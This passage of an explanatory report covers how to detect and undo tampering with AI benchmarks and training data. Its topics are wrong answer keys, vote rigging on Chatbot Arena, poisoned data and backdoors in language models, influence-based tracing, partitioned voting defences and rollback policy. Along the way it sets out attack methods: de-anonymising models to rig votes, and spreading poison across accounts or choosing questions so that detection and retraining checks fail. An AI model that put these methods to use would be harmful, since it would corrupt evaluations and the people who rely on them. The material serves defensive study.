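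The method needs no examples of wrong keys, but measuring its precision required a standard. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read other models' arguments for and against each key and give a verdict. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, setting aside questions with no single best answer. The method flagged 874 questions in all, and GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of them had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions the method did not flag.

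GPT-5.4's verdicts are not an independent check, because it may make the same mistakes as other strong models. Removing it from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but that doesn't rule out errors that all the models share. The researchers also read the questions at the top of the ranking and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes approved the answer key for a question that had no single best answer.

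A maintainer can use far fewer than 114 models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious questions was 98% with all 114, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A cruder method counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. It needs no curve fitting and, with the full panel, reached 91.5% precision among the 200 most suspicious questions.

The method also flags some sound questions. On a hard question with a tempting wrong option, weak models may guess at random while strong models all choose that option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Land and Bikel think this explains six flagged questions in GPQA Diamond, whose keys they assumed to be correct. They therefore recommend reviewing flagged questions before changing any keys.

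The researchers studied existing errors and didn't test the method against deliberate tampering. It should work well on the two changed questions in the opening example if most strong models gave the same answer as A. A careful tamperer would choose questions on which strong models disagree, because the curve for such a question is nearly flat under either key. Questions that every model is marked wrong on need a separate check, since the researchers had to leave them out of the fit. There were 27 of these, ignoring the panel's six specialised scoring models.

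### Models that agree with wrong keys

The same results can show whether a model matches the wrong keys unusually often. Most models should do badly on questions with wrong keys, because they lose the mark for giving the right answer. On the benchmarks that compare responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the keys the method flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. It is a reward model, whose scores developers use to train other models, and it ranked high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

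One possible explanation is that the model learned the wrong keys. Its developer trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may overlap with the material behind the benchmarks. The developer could also have used benchmark scores to tune the model or choose among versions of it, without training on the questions. Or the model may share a bias with whoever wrote the keys, such as a preference for short answers. Land and Bikel could not tell these explanations apart because the developer has not released the training data. They call the agreement a "screening signal, not proof".

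Tampering would produce the same agreement if someone changed the keys to match a model's answers. The edit history can help identify this. A model released before a key changed can't have learned the new key, so if it matches many recently changed keys that are wrong, the maintainer should look at who proposed the changes. But a model matching keys from the benchmark's first release is no reason to suspect the contributors.

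### Checking tasks that run programs

A programming task can go wrong in more places than a multiple-choice question. It has instructions, a reference solution, a test program that scores the model's work, and an environment (the software and files on the machine where everything runs). Each part may look fine to a reviewer who reads it separately.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model all four parts and asks it to find contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, the instructions for one task named a file that the reference solution did not use. Another task asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the test program checked for their ordinary names, so it would reject an answer that followed the instructions. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts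 had reviewed the tasks without catching these problems. They later confirmed 12 defects that the BenchGuard team reported.

The fairest test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had revised 17 of them, and the team split those revisions into 24 problems. Five models from three companies together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The experts did their review without BenchGuard, though several of the paper's authors are affiliated with Phylo, the company that published the revisions. Checking all 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

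The models also reported 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor complaints. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that did not match an expert's revision and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency. These 24 fell into five groups of problems. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the experts had not marked it. No model reported an ambiguous definition of a "frequency ratio" that the experts had marked. Requiring at least three models to agree would have shortened the list but cut the exact matches from 20 to 11.

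BenchGuard could catch a tamperer who changes a test program to reject a rival's valid answers, because the new test would contradict the instructions. It would probably miss one who changed the instructions, solution and test together to suit one model, because the four parts would still agree. Only a comparison with the previous version would show that the task had changed.

### Hiding the key from the checkers

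A model that sees a plausible answer key may accept it even if it is wrong. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the key from the models that check it. Its system audits benchmarks in which a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Four models each receive the question, a description of the database and any hints, and write their own query. The system runs all the queries and compares their results with those of the benchmark's reference query.

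If each model were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong and agreed with each other would be at most 1.5% (0.35⁴). Real models share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this figure suggests. All four agreed on only about half the tasks in BIRD, the main benchmark in the study.

SALUS therefore combines 44 simple rules. Some compare the results, others compare the structure of the queries, and others check for clues in the question, such as whether a "how many" question leads to a count. The system uses the tasks on which the rules agree most strongly to learn which model to trust on which kind of query, and needs no human verdicts for this training.

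On 298 tasks that people had checked, 91% of SALUS's flags were right, and it found 93% of the wrong annotations. But more than half of those tasks had errors, because the researchers had added 109 known ones. A random sample of 200 tasks gives a better idea of how SALUS would perform in practice.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an error | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Correct tasks | 15 | 117 | 132 |

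The system's precision was 81%, so about one flag in five was wrong. Precision fell to 77% when the team kept the sampled tasks entirely out of the system's training. A plain majority vote among the four models had a lower precision, 71%, but still found 88% of the errors, so a maintainer who can tolerate more false alarms could start with that.

SALUS was weakest when the data itself was inconsistent, as when two tables give different dates for the same post. It found only four of seven such errors in the larger set, because all four models could query the same bad data and get the same result as the reference. A wrong query can also return the right result on the current database by chance. The human standard is imperfect too, since two doctoral students working independently agreed on 86% of the tasks and two professors settled the rest.

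Running the models on all 1,534 tasks in BIRD's public development set would cost about $51. After correcting for false flags and misses, Zhou and colleagues estimated that 37% of the tasks in the November 2025 release had errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. The estimate for Spider, another SQL benchmark, was 27%. BIRD's maintainers had run a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers before the November release, yet 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample remained.

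### Why a wrong key is weak evidence

Errors are also common in carefully built benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems and scores each fix by running tests. In 2024, OpenAI had people review the tasks to filter out unreliable ones. In February 2026, the company published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

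Those 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. A test writer can easily check for one particular solution and forget that others would work, so these flaws could have arisen without a rival planting them.

Suppose a benchmark of 500 questions has 50 honest errors and a tamperer adds two more. Even someone who knew about the tampering would have only a 2 in 52 chance, or about 4%, of finding a tampered question by picking one of the errors at random. If there were only a one in 20 chance that anyone had tampered, the chance of finding one would be about 0.2%.

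Finding wrong answers in a benchmark's key helps improve the benchmark but is little evidence of tampering. Comparing versions of the key is more informative. An answer that was wrong from the start is probably an honest mistake, but if a contributor replaced a right answer with a wrong one and called it a correction, the change at least needs an explanation.

### Rescoring a fixed panel after every edit

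A maintainer can track those changes without rerunning any models. The maintainer first seals a reference copy of the benchmark by signing its manifest and storing the copy where the people who approve edits can't alter it. The maintainer then runs a fixed panel of perhaps 20 models from several developers on that copy and keeps every answer, not just the scores. After each edit to the key, a program regrades the stored answers and records which models gained or lost a point. Land and Bikel also recommend storing answers question by question, so that maintainers can repeat an audit cheaply. They have deposited theirs in a public collection called Every Eval Ever.

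In the opening example, rescoring would show that two edits had changed which model ranked first. The maintainer could then read both questions before releasing the new version. Rescoring works even for a single edit if the panel includes the models whose ranks changed.

With more edits, the maintainer can also test whether they favour one developer. The maintainer picks two models of about equal ability from different developers and counts only the edits that helped one relative to the other. If the edits don't favour either developer, each is equally likely to help either model. If ten contributors each change one answer to favour model A, all ten edits help the same model, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times (2/2¹⁰). Two edits would help the same model half the time, so with only two the test adds nothing to reading them. Comparing every pair among six developers takes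 15 tests, and the chance that at least one gives a ten-out-of-ten result by chance is up to 3%.

Coin tosses are a poor null hypothesis if one of the two models is better than the other, because honest corrections replace wrong answers with right ones and so help whichever model was right more often. It is safer to compare the suspect edits with other corrections to the same benchmark. Suppose 60 corrections affected A and B differently, and 33 of them favoured B. Suppose also that ten of the 60 came from a group of accounts that volunteers had already reported for some other reason, and that nine of those ten favoured B. Ten corrections drawn at random from the 60 would include nine or more favouring B only about 1.5% of the time.

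Even corrections that strongly favor one company can have an innocent cause. A company's staff naturally look into the questions their own model got wrong and report the wrong answer keys they find. Each correction may be right, but together they raise the company's score relative to its rivals, because nobody has looked as hard at the questions where a wrong key hurt those rivals. It is better to run a general audit, review everything it flags, and publish all the corrections together than to reject correct reports, which would leave known errors in the benchmark.

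The panel's stored answers can't be used for a question whose wording has changed, so the maintainer has to run the models again on both wordings. For programming tasks, the maintainer only needs to keep the code each model wrote and run the new tests on it. Withdrawn questions should count as edits too, since removing a question that a model fails raises that model's score. A tamperer may be trying to raise the score of a model that isn't in the panel, perhaps one that hasn't been released yet. Once that model is available, the maintainer can run it on both the sealed copy and the current version to see whether it gained more from the edits than similar models did. Keeping some of the panel's answers private also helps, because a tamperer then can't plan a set of edits that looks balanced.

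### Leaderboards built on public votes

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these, a user types a request, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. A program then gives each model a rating, r, that best fits all the votes under this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

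This is the same curve as in item response theory, with a rival model in place of a question. A model rated 100 points above its rival should win about 64% of their contests.

Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that voters can easily identify the models anyway. The researchers, from Google and several universities, collected replies from 22 models and trained a simple program to recognise each model by the words it used. With well-chosen requests, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the program recognised the model being promoted.

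| Model promoted in the simulation | Change in rank | Votes | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs few votes but many requests, because the site picks models at random and the target model rarely appears. Limiting requests from each account or network address would therefore make the attack much harder.

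*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem. All the ratings depend on each other, so a vote can help a model that isn't in the contest. If the favoured model is just behind a rival, for example, the attacker can vote against that rival whenever it appears. In the paper's experiments, the attacker tried to recognise every model and chose each vote for its effect on the favoured one.

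They tested this on 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, using a copy of the system, not the live site. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 added votes raised the favourite by about ten places, compared with about four for an attacker who acted only when the favourite appeared. Even if the favourite never appeared, it rose by five or six places. Min and colleagues say that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank. In a smaller but more realistic trial with 25 models, the attacker had to guess identities from the replies, and four favourites rose by three to five places on average, depending on the method. Most of the favoured models were far from the top, so the results don't show that a similar number of votes could move a model into first place.

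The team tried three defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend an account that casts the same vote many times in a row | Removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the favourite was absent |
| Flag accounts whose votes differ from those of normal users | Caught some attackers, but mixing in about 20% normal votes cut detection to 20% |
| Discard votes for a model that past ratings made a clear underdog | Reduced a gain of nine or ten places to six or seven |

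The last defence does not depend on recognising accounts, so it still works if the attacker has many of them. But it throws away honest votes. If a model has a 70% chance of winning, its opponent should win 30% of the time, and discarding those wins would exaggerate the model's lead.

Tests of single accounts can miss an operator who has many, so the maintainer can also look at all the votes on a model. Suppose a model normally wins half of its 3,000 contests in a month, and 300 accounts each add one dishonest vote for it. No single account looks odd, but the model's share of wins rises to 54.5%, about five standard deviations above normal. An update to the model or a change in its opponents could cause the same rise, so the maintainer has to rule those out. The test would also miss most of the votes in Min's attack, because those votes are cast in contests between other models.

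Both teams told Chatbot Arena's developers about the problem, in August and September 2024. In a note in the Google and university team's paper, the developers said they weren't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and they were adding logins and another test to block automated voting. The researchers estimated that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive. The developers' statement is reassuring only to the extent that their detection works, since an attacker who mixed in enough normal votes could have escaped notice.

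*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) used data from LMArena, the same platform under a later name, to test three kinds of manipulation: casting dishonest votes, choosing which models to enter, and choosing which requests to send. It found that each could change the rankings. Its main results assume that the manipulator can identify the models, and the dataset was smaller than the full leaderboard, where manipulation would probably require more votes.

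## Tracing a model's behaviour back to contributors

The checks so far start from the dataset, but sometimes the first sign of tampering is a trained model that behaves oddly. For example, it might recommend one airline whenever a user asks about travel insurance. An investigator can work backwards by reproducing the behaviour, finding the training items that influence it most and grouping them by contributor. Retraining the model without the suspect group then shows whether the behaviour goes away.

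One strange answer may be due to chance, so the investigator should ask the question many times in different wordings and put the same questions to a model trained on an older version of the data. Setting aside half of the questions for the final test also helps.

The investigator also has to choose how to express the behaviour as a number, and this choice can decide whether tracing works. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes searches for the training items behind backdoors in language models with about 8 billion parameters. In one test, a tracing method ranked a random bad item above a random clean one 79% of the time when it used the model's whole response, but only 52% when it used the model's explanation, where guessing would give 50%. Another method scored 45% with the whole response and 73% with the margin between possible answers. Even with the margin, only about a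 third of the items in its top 5% were bad, compared with 11% for random picks.

### Estimating an item's influence

The most direct way to measure an item's effect is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 10 million items would take 10 million training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls such retraining typically infeasible and explains the usual substitute, which relies on gradients.

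A model's loss on a text measures how improbable the model finds that text. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased. An influence function combines two gradients:

influence = −g_odd · H⁻¹ g_item

Here g_odd is the gradient for the odd answer, g_item is the gradient for a training item, and H is a matrix describing how gradients change with the parameters. The result estimates how the loss on the odd answer would change if the item counted slightly more in training. A large negative value means the item made the odd answer more likely.

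For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so programs have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks.

Gradient similarity avoids H. It compares the directions of the two gradients at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

similarity = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine of the angle between g_item and g_odd)

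The learning rate is the size of the training steps at that checkpoint. A high score means that training on the item pushed the model towards the odd answer.

Using the cosine stops items with large gradients from dominating. Suppose g_odd is (1, 0), item A has gradient (0.1, 0) and item B has gradient (3, 4). A's gradient points in the same direction as g_odd and has a cosine of 1, while B's has a cosine of 0.6. Without the correction for length, A would score 0.1 and B would score 3.

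### Adding up a contributor's scores

Influence scores add up like the small shifts in content described earlier. Suppose one contributor's 400 tampered items score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than honest items. Few of them would stand out among 100,000 honest items, but their total would be six standard deviations above the total expected from 400 independent honest items.

*ANML* (2026) reports a small experiment using images of digits, with 40% of the data corrupted. As the corruption became subtler, the improvement from scoring single items fell from 58% to 17%, while the improvement from scoring whole contributors stayed between 74% and 88%. Each condition had only five trials.

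A total or average can also hide tampering if a contributor mixes a few very bad items with many honest ones. If 32 of a contributor's 5,000 items score 0.8 and the rest score 0, the average across all items is about 0.005, while the average of the top 32 is 0.8.

### Tracing poison to data owners

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) applies this top-scores approach to organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. In most of the experiments, ten data owners supplied roughly equal shares of the data, and one to four of them were malicious.

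During training, the program saves 20 to 50 checkpoints and, at each one, a gradient for every item. It computes these gradients for only the last layer or two of the model and compresses each to 64 numbers or fewer. When someone later reports an error, the program scores the stored gradients against the error's gradient and averages each owner's highest scores, usually the top 32. It flags owners whose average exceeds a threshold chosen to give a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary errors.

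The team tested ten attacks on four datasets: two of pictures, one of film reviews and one of software files, some of them malware. They compared UTrace with approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to forget one owner's data and checks whether the error disappears. The table gives detection rates for malicious owners in six of the tests.

| Attack | UTrace, one bad owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one bad owner | Unlearning, four |
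|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a trigger and false labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| False labels on a group of similar pictures | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Slight changes that make the model misread one picture | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Slight changes that plant a backdoor | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |
| Film reviews rewritten in biblical style | 100% | 85% | 86% | 5% |
| Software files with a trigger in influential features | 100% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

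Spreading the harm over more owners made it harder to trace, especially by unlearning. The total number of bad items stayed the same, so each malicious owner had fewer of them. In the trigger attack with 20 owners, UTrace caught 89% of the malicious owners when there were two of them, but 43% when there were eight.

When four owners shared the attack on a single picture, UTrace flagged none of them, but the owner with the highest score was always malicious. A maintainer could therefore use the scores to decide whom to investigate next, even when none is high enough to justify an accusation.

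UTrace would need changes for a typical shared dataset. Someone with 10,000 items will usually have higher top scores than someone with 50, just by chance, so the maintainer should compare contributors who have similar numbers of items. The best number of scores to average depends on the attack. With four malicious owners, averaging the top 64 scores instead of the top 32 reduced detection of the trigger attack from nearly 100% to below 40%, but averaging 256 worked best against the false labels. The experiments also used classifiers, which are simpler than models that write text.

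### Confirming the cause by retraining

High scores are only estimates, so the investigator needs to check them by retraining the model without the suspects. Removing suspects one at a time can wrongly clear every member of a coordinated group. Suppose ten accounts each add 50 copies of a poisoned document, and 250 copies are enough to plant a backdoor. Removing any one account leaves 450 copies, so the backdoor survives. Training on honest data plus one account's 50 copies may not produce the backdoor either. The investigator can see the harm only by testing the accounts as a group.

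Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. If some model can fit both the honest data and the bad data as well as possible, perfect training leads to the same set of models for any mixture of the two. So removing one of several identical bad contributors changes the mixture but not the result. Gradient similarity avoids this problem because, at a given checkpoint, an item's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it remain.

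The investigator should remove the whole suspect group's items, retrain the model, and ask it the questions that were set aside at the start. For comparison, other training runs should each leave out one honest group with as many items on similar subjects, because removing any large block of text can change a model. If the odd answer appears 70% of the time in the original model, 5% without the suspects' items, and 66–73% without each honest group's items, this would be strong evidence that the suspects' items caused the behaviour. A fall to only 40% could mean that some accounts are missing from the suspect group.

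Retraining can show that a group's items changed the model, but not that the group meant harm. Accurate, openly contributed passages about animal welfare might also change a model's answers.

*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers also rely on indirect tests because retraining language models is expensive. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before training on any of the suspect items takes less compute than full retraining, as does repeating only the further training if the items entered at that stage. Using a smaller model takes even less, but it may never learn the behaviour.

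### Influence scores in poisoned summarisers

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, looked for poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune nine summarisation models. They altered example summaries to reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or bias the description of a social group. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the most influential fifth of the examples contained 71–86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack. That range comes from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 87–89%.

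Bad examples were usefully concentrated in the top fifth, but most of that fifth was still clean. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples were bad, the top 2,000 would contain 710 to 860 of the bad ones. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore added checks for each type of attack, such as whether a positive document had a negative summary. After these checks, 86–96% of the flagged examples were bad.

Some of the reported detection rates, which range from 84% to 94%, are higher than the share of bad examples that reached the checks, so the rates presumably leave out bad examples outside the top fifth. If so, the whole process found about 60–80% of all the bad examples. The checks also depended on knowing what kinds of tampering to look for.

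When the team spread the bad examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90% to 74%. Calculating influence took 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Retraining a model without the flagged examples took about 18 minutes in the team's main comparison, so retraining can be a practical way to confirm the result when the suspect data was added during a short period of further training.

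### Cost and accuracy at larger scale

Tracing through the original training of a large model is much harder. According to *Influcoder* (2026), the computation required grows with both the number of training items and the number of answers under investigation, and is prohibitive for modern training sets. The paper's method trains a small model, which needs less computation, to imitate the influence rankings.

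Storage is becoming less of an obstacle. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on the LoRIF method, which other researchers have applied to models with 70 billion parameters. LoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024. For 10 million documents and 80 layers, at two bytes per number, that is about 100 gigabytes instead of 1.6 terabytes. The method still has to compute a gradient for every document, which takes roughly as much computation as one training pass over the data.

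Accuracy is less certain. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tests gradient methods against actual retraining on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Keeping 8,192 gradient entries instead of 512 brought the estimates closer to the retraining results but took longer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether gradients are worth using. On some benchmarks they do worse than BM25, a standard text search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and on others better.

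An investigator can start with text search, which takes little compute, then calculate gradients for a shorter list of perhaps 100,000 documents. The list should include a random sample of documents the search didn't return, because the text that causes a behaviour may share few words with it.

### Training in groups and voting

A developer can also limit the effect of bad items before anyone notices a problem. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into separate groups, trained one model on each, and had the models vote on every answer. A hash of each item determines its group, so adding or removing one item changes only one group and at most one vote.

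Suppose 50 models vote 36 to 14 for an answer. Corrupting a group can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After ten such moves the vote is 26 to 24, so corrupting any 10 groups can't change the answer. An eleventh would produce a tie. If ties go against the original winner, the number of corrupted groups that a vote can withstand is

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two answers. Here that is 21 / 2, or 10 after rounding.

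The guarantee limits the number of corrupted groups, not the number of dishonest people. When the hash depends on an item's content, a contributor's items are spread across the groups, so an account with 200 items would have items in about 49 of the 50 groups.

The developer could instead put all of each account's items in a single group. The 36-to-14 vote would then withstand any 10 dishonest accounts, one more than the nine sockpuppets in the campaign that 4hgoat belonged to. But an operator can open more accounts, and the network around AGRA's Wikipedia page reportedly had 26. If the developer assigned accounts to groups at random, a network of that size would land in about 20 groups, including about 15 of the 36 that voted for the winner. Switching those 15 votes would make the winner lose 29 to 21.

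Grouping linked accounts together would restore the guarantee, but only if the developer had found all the links. Pages with many editors are also a problem because they don't belong to any one account, so the method suits collections of separately written items better than wikis.

Each model is also trained on only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images.

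| Groups | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed pictures that half of the test answers withstand | Total training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 45% | None, as under half are correct | 300 minutes |

Researchers have since strengthened the guarantee without using more data. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote in which every model chooses between the top two answers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses overlapping groups, which raises the share of answers with a guarantee by up to 3 to 5 percentage points.

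For language models, the main obstacle is the computing needed to run so many at once. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, with 100 examples per copy. The copies' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For a typical request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the choice of tool. But an answer took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computing.

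That guarantee covers only the further training. All 500 copies started from the same model, so a backdoor from its original training could affect every vote. Training a separate model from scratch for each group would be far more expensive, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that voting methods may need thousands of times more data than a single model.

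Voting can still help when the guarantee doesn't apply. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data and divided it among 20 models, so the bad examples almost certainly reached every group. The attack's highest success rate was 6%, compared with 49% for a single model. One possible reason is that each model saw only about a twentieth of the bad examples.

Training a separate model on each group also makes tracing easier. If four of 50 models give the odd answer, the investigator can start with those four groups. Retraining one of their models takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to retrain all 50.

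### When tracing fails

All these tracing methods need an example of the bad behaviour. If nobody has tried a backdoor's trigger, there is no bad behaviour to trace. This problem also limited the model audits in the Phantom Transfer study.

A tamperer may also try to mislead the investigation. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report errors are honest, and they warn that a malicious report could incriminate an innocent data owner. They also suspect that poisoned data could cause an error without resembling it, by changing how the model represents its inputs. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely considered participants who manipulate attribution scores. An investigator should reproduce a reported error independently before tracing it.

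Tracing can't identify a contributor without the edit history. Gradient-based tracing may identify a page, but the page may have had 40 editors, and only the history shows who added the sentence that affected the model. If the developer has discarded the history, the investigator can use the wiki's own copy, provided that it still exists and the developer recorded the page's address and the snapshot date. Text extraction, duplicate removal and rewriting can all break the link between a training item and its source page, so the developer should keep each item's identifier through every processing step.

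## Deciding what to do and restoring the dataset

None of these tests gives certainty, so a maintainer usually has to act on a list of suspects that includes some honest people. The maintainer can watch the accounts, quarantine their edits (keep them out of releases during an investigation), revert the edits, or withdraw the whole dataset.

The rules suggested below are for edits that are suspect mainly because of who made them, not for plain errors.

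| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One weak sign, such as a high similarity score | Any maintainer |
| Quarantine | A sign that innocent explanations don't account for, with a release approaching | One maintainer, who tells the contributors |
| Revert | Edits that misstate their sources, or strong evidence of a hidden shared plan | Two people who didn't run the test |
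| Withdraw | Serious harm from continued use, or damage too widespread to list | The maintainers and outside experts, with a right of appeal |

Contributors to OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, follow a similar principle. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Change rollback*, they should contact the person who made an edit and wait at least a week before reverting it, unless the edit is blatant vandalism or was automated and never discussed. A quarantine lets a dataset maintainer wait that long without releasing suspect edits.

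Maintainers may be reluctant to withdraw a benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have little reason to give up benchmarks that make their models look good, and that a benchmark's developers may want to protect their earlier work. Some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer. The paper proposes that government agencies or industry panels should also be able to deprecate a benchmark, which means declaring that people should stop using it to evaluate models. Developers could appeal or propose withdrawing only part of the benchmark. However, maintainers should take down unlawful content without waiting for a panel.

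### Twenty flagged accounts and 400 edits

Suppose a release is due and a test flags 20 accounts that made 20 edits each. Past cases suggest that such flags are right for 90% of accounts. On average, 18 of the accounts are tampering and two are honest, so the 400 edits include 360 tampered ones and 40 honest ones.

| Choice | Tampered edits in the release | Honest edits missing from it |
|---|---|---|
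| Leave everything in | 360 | 0 |
| Take everything out | 0 | 40 |
| Read every edit and take out those that look wrong | 72 | 2 |

The last row assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of tampered edits and wrongly reject 5% of honest ones. At 15 minutes per edit, the review would take 100 hours. If the tampering were subtle and reviewers recognised only 30% of tampered edits, 252 of those edits would stay in the release.

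With 40 tampered edits and 360 honest ones, removing all 400 is better than keeping them all if one tampered edit does more than nine times the harm of one missing honest edit (360/40). That may often be true, because the honest edits can return in the next release, but nobody can recall the tampered ones from copies people have downloaded. The best choice here is probably to quarantine all 400, then restore each edit once an unconnected contributor has checked it against its source.

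The calculation assumes that the 18 accounts made only bad edits. If half of their edits were ordinary work meant to earn trust, only 180 of the 400 edits would be bad, and reverting all 400 would remove more good edits than bad ones.

The errors may also occur together. If there is a 90% chance that the 20 accounts are one ring of sockpuppets and a 10% chance that they are one university class, then either all 400 edits are tampered or all are honest. The expected number of honest edits is still 40, but the true number is either 0 or 400. One email to the supposed teacher could then be more useful than 100 hours of reading.

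### Rollback by item, contributor or date

Once the maintainer decides to revert, they can use several methods to choose which edits to undo. Suppose contributors have made 10,000 edits since the campaign began, and another 90 tampered edits came from accounts the test missed.

| Method | Tampered edits removed, out of 450 | Honest edits removed |
|---|---|---|
| By item: undo flagged edits that reviewers reject | 288 | 2 |
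| By contributor: undo everything from the 20 accounts | 360 | 40 |
| By date: return to the last version before the campaign | 450 | 9,550 |

Rollback by date doesn't require a list of suspects, but it discards everyone's work since that date and depends on knowing when the campaign began. It works well when a benchmark had few honest edits in the period, or when someone used a maintainer's stolen account to change thousands of items overnight. A maintainer can also combine methods, for example by restoring an earlier version of the answer key and removing only the flagged accounts' edits elsewhere.

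In 2012, OpenStreetMap carried out a very large rollback by contributor because it was changing its licence and had to remove the work of people who hadn't agreed. OpenStreetMap's *automated redactions complete* (2012) announced that the map had kept more than 99% of its data, but the losses were concentrated in a few areas, particularly Poland and Australia. One mapper commented that early contributors had drawn the most important roads and then left the project, so the map now had motorways cut into pieces and roads "connecting nothing with nothing". Before removing a contributor's work, a maintainer should therefore check what share of each subject would be lost, as well as what share of the whole dataset.

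The removal program also made mistakes. In the forum thread *Redaction :-(*, a mapper complained that it had deleted too much in Poland, even though it had a list of the edits from his old account that it was allowed to keep. The project stopped the program in Poland while the team looked for a solution. Running a rollback on a private copy first could reveal such mistakes before they reach users.

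### Honest work built on a tampered edit

A rollback is simple if nobody has changed the item since. OpenStreetMap's contributors call this a clean revert, and they call it a dirty revert if somebody has. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Database License/Changes in the API* gives an example from the licence change, in which the second contributor was the one who hadn't agreed:

| Version | Made by | Content |
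|---|---|---|
| 1 | First contributor | Restaurant |
| 2 | Second contributor | Restaurant, serves pizza |
| 3 | Third contributor | Restaurant, serves pizza, called Luigi's |
| 4 | Removal program | Restaurant, called Luigi's |

Returning to version 1 would have lost the name, and version 3 still contained the pizza, so the program created a new version with only the acceptable parts. It also hid versions 2 and 3 from the public history because both contained material that the project could no longer publish. After tampering, however, it is usually better to leave the old versions visible as evidence.

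This worked because the restaurant's name didn't depend on its menu. Suppose instead that a tamperer changes an airline's crash count from 12 to 2, and an honest contributor later adds that this is the lowest figure in the industry. Restoring the 12 leaves a false comparison in another sentence, and the software reports no conflict. On a benchmark, someone may have reworded a question to fit a tampered answer, so restoring the old answer makes the item wrong again. So a person has to read everything later contributors added to the item.

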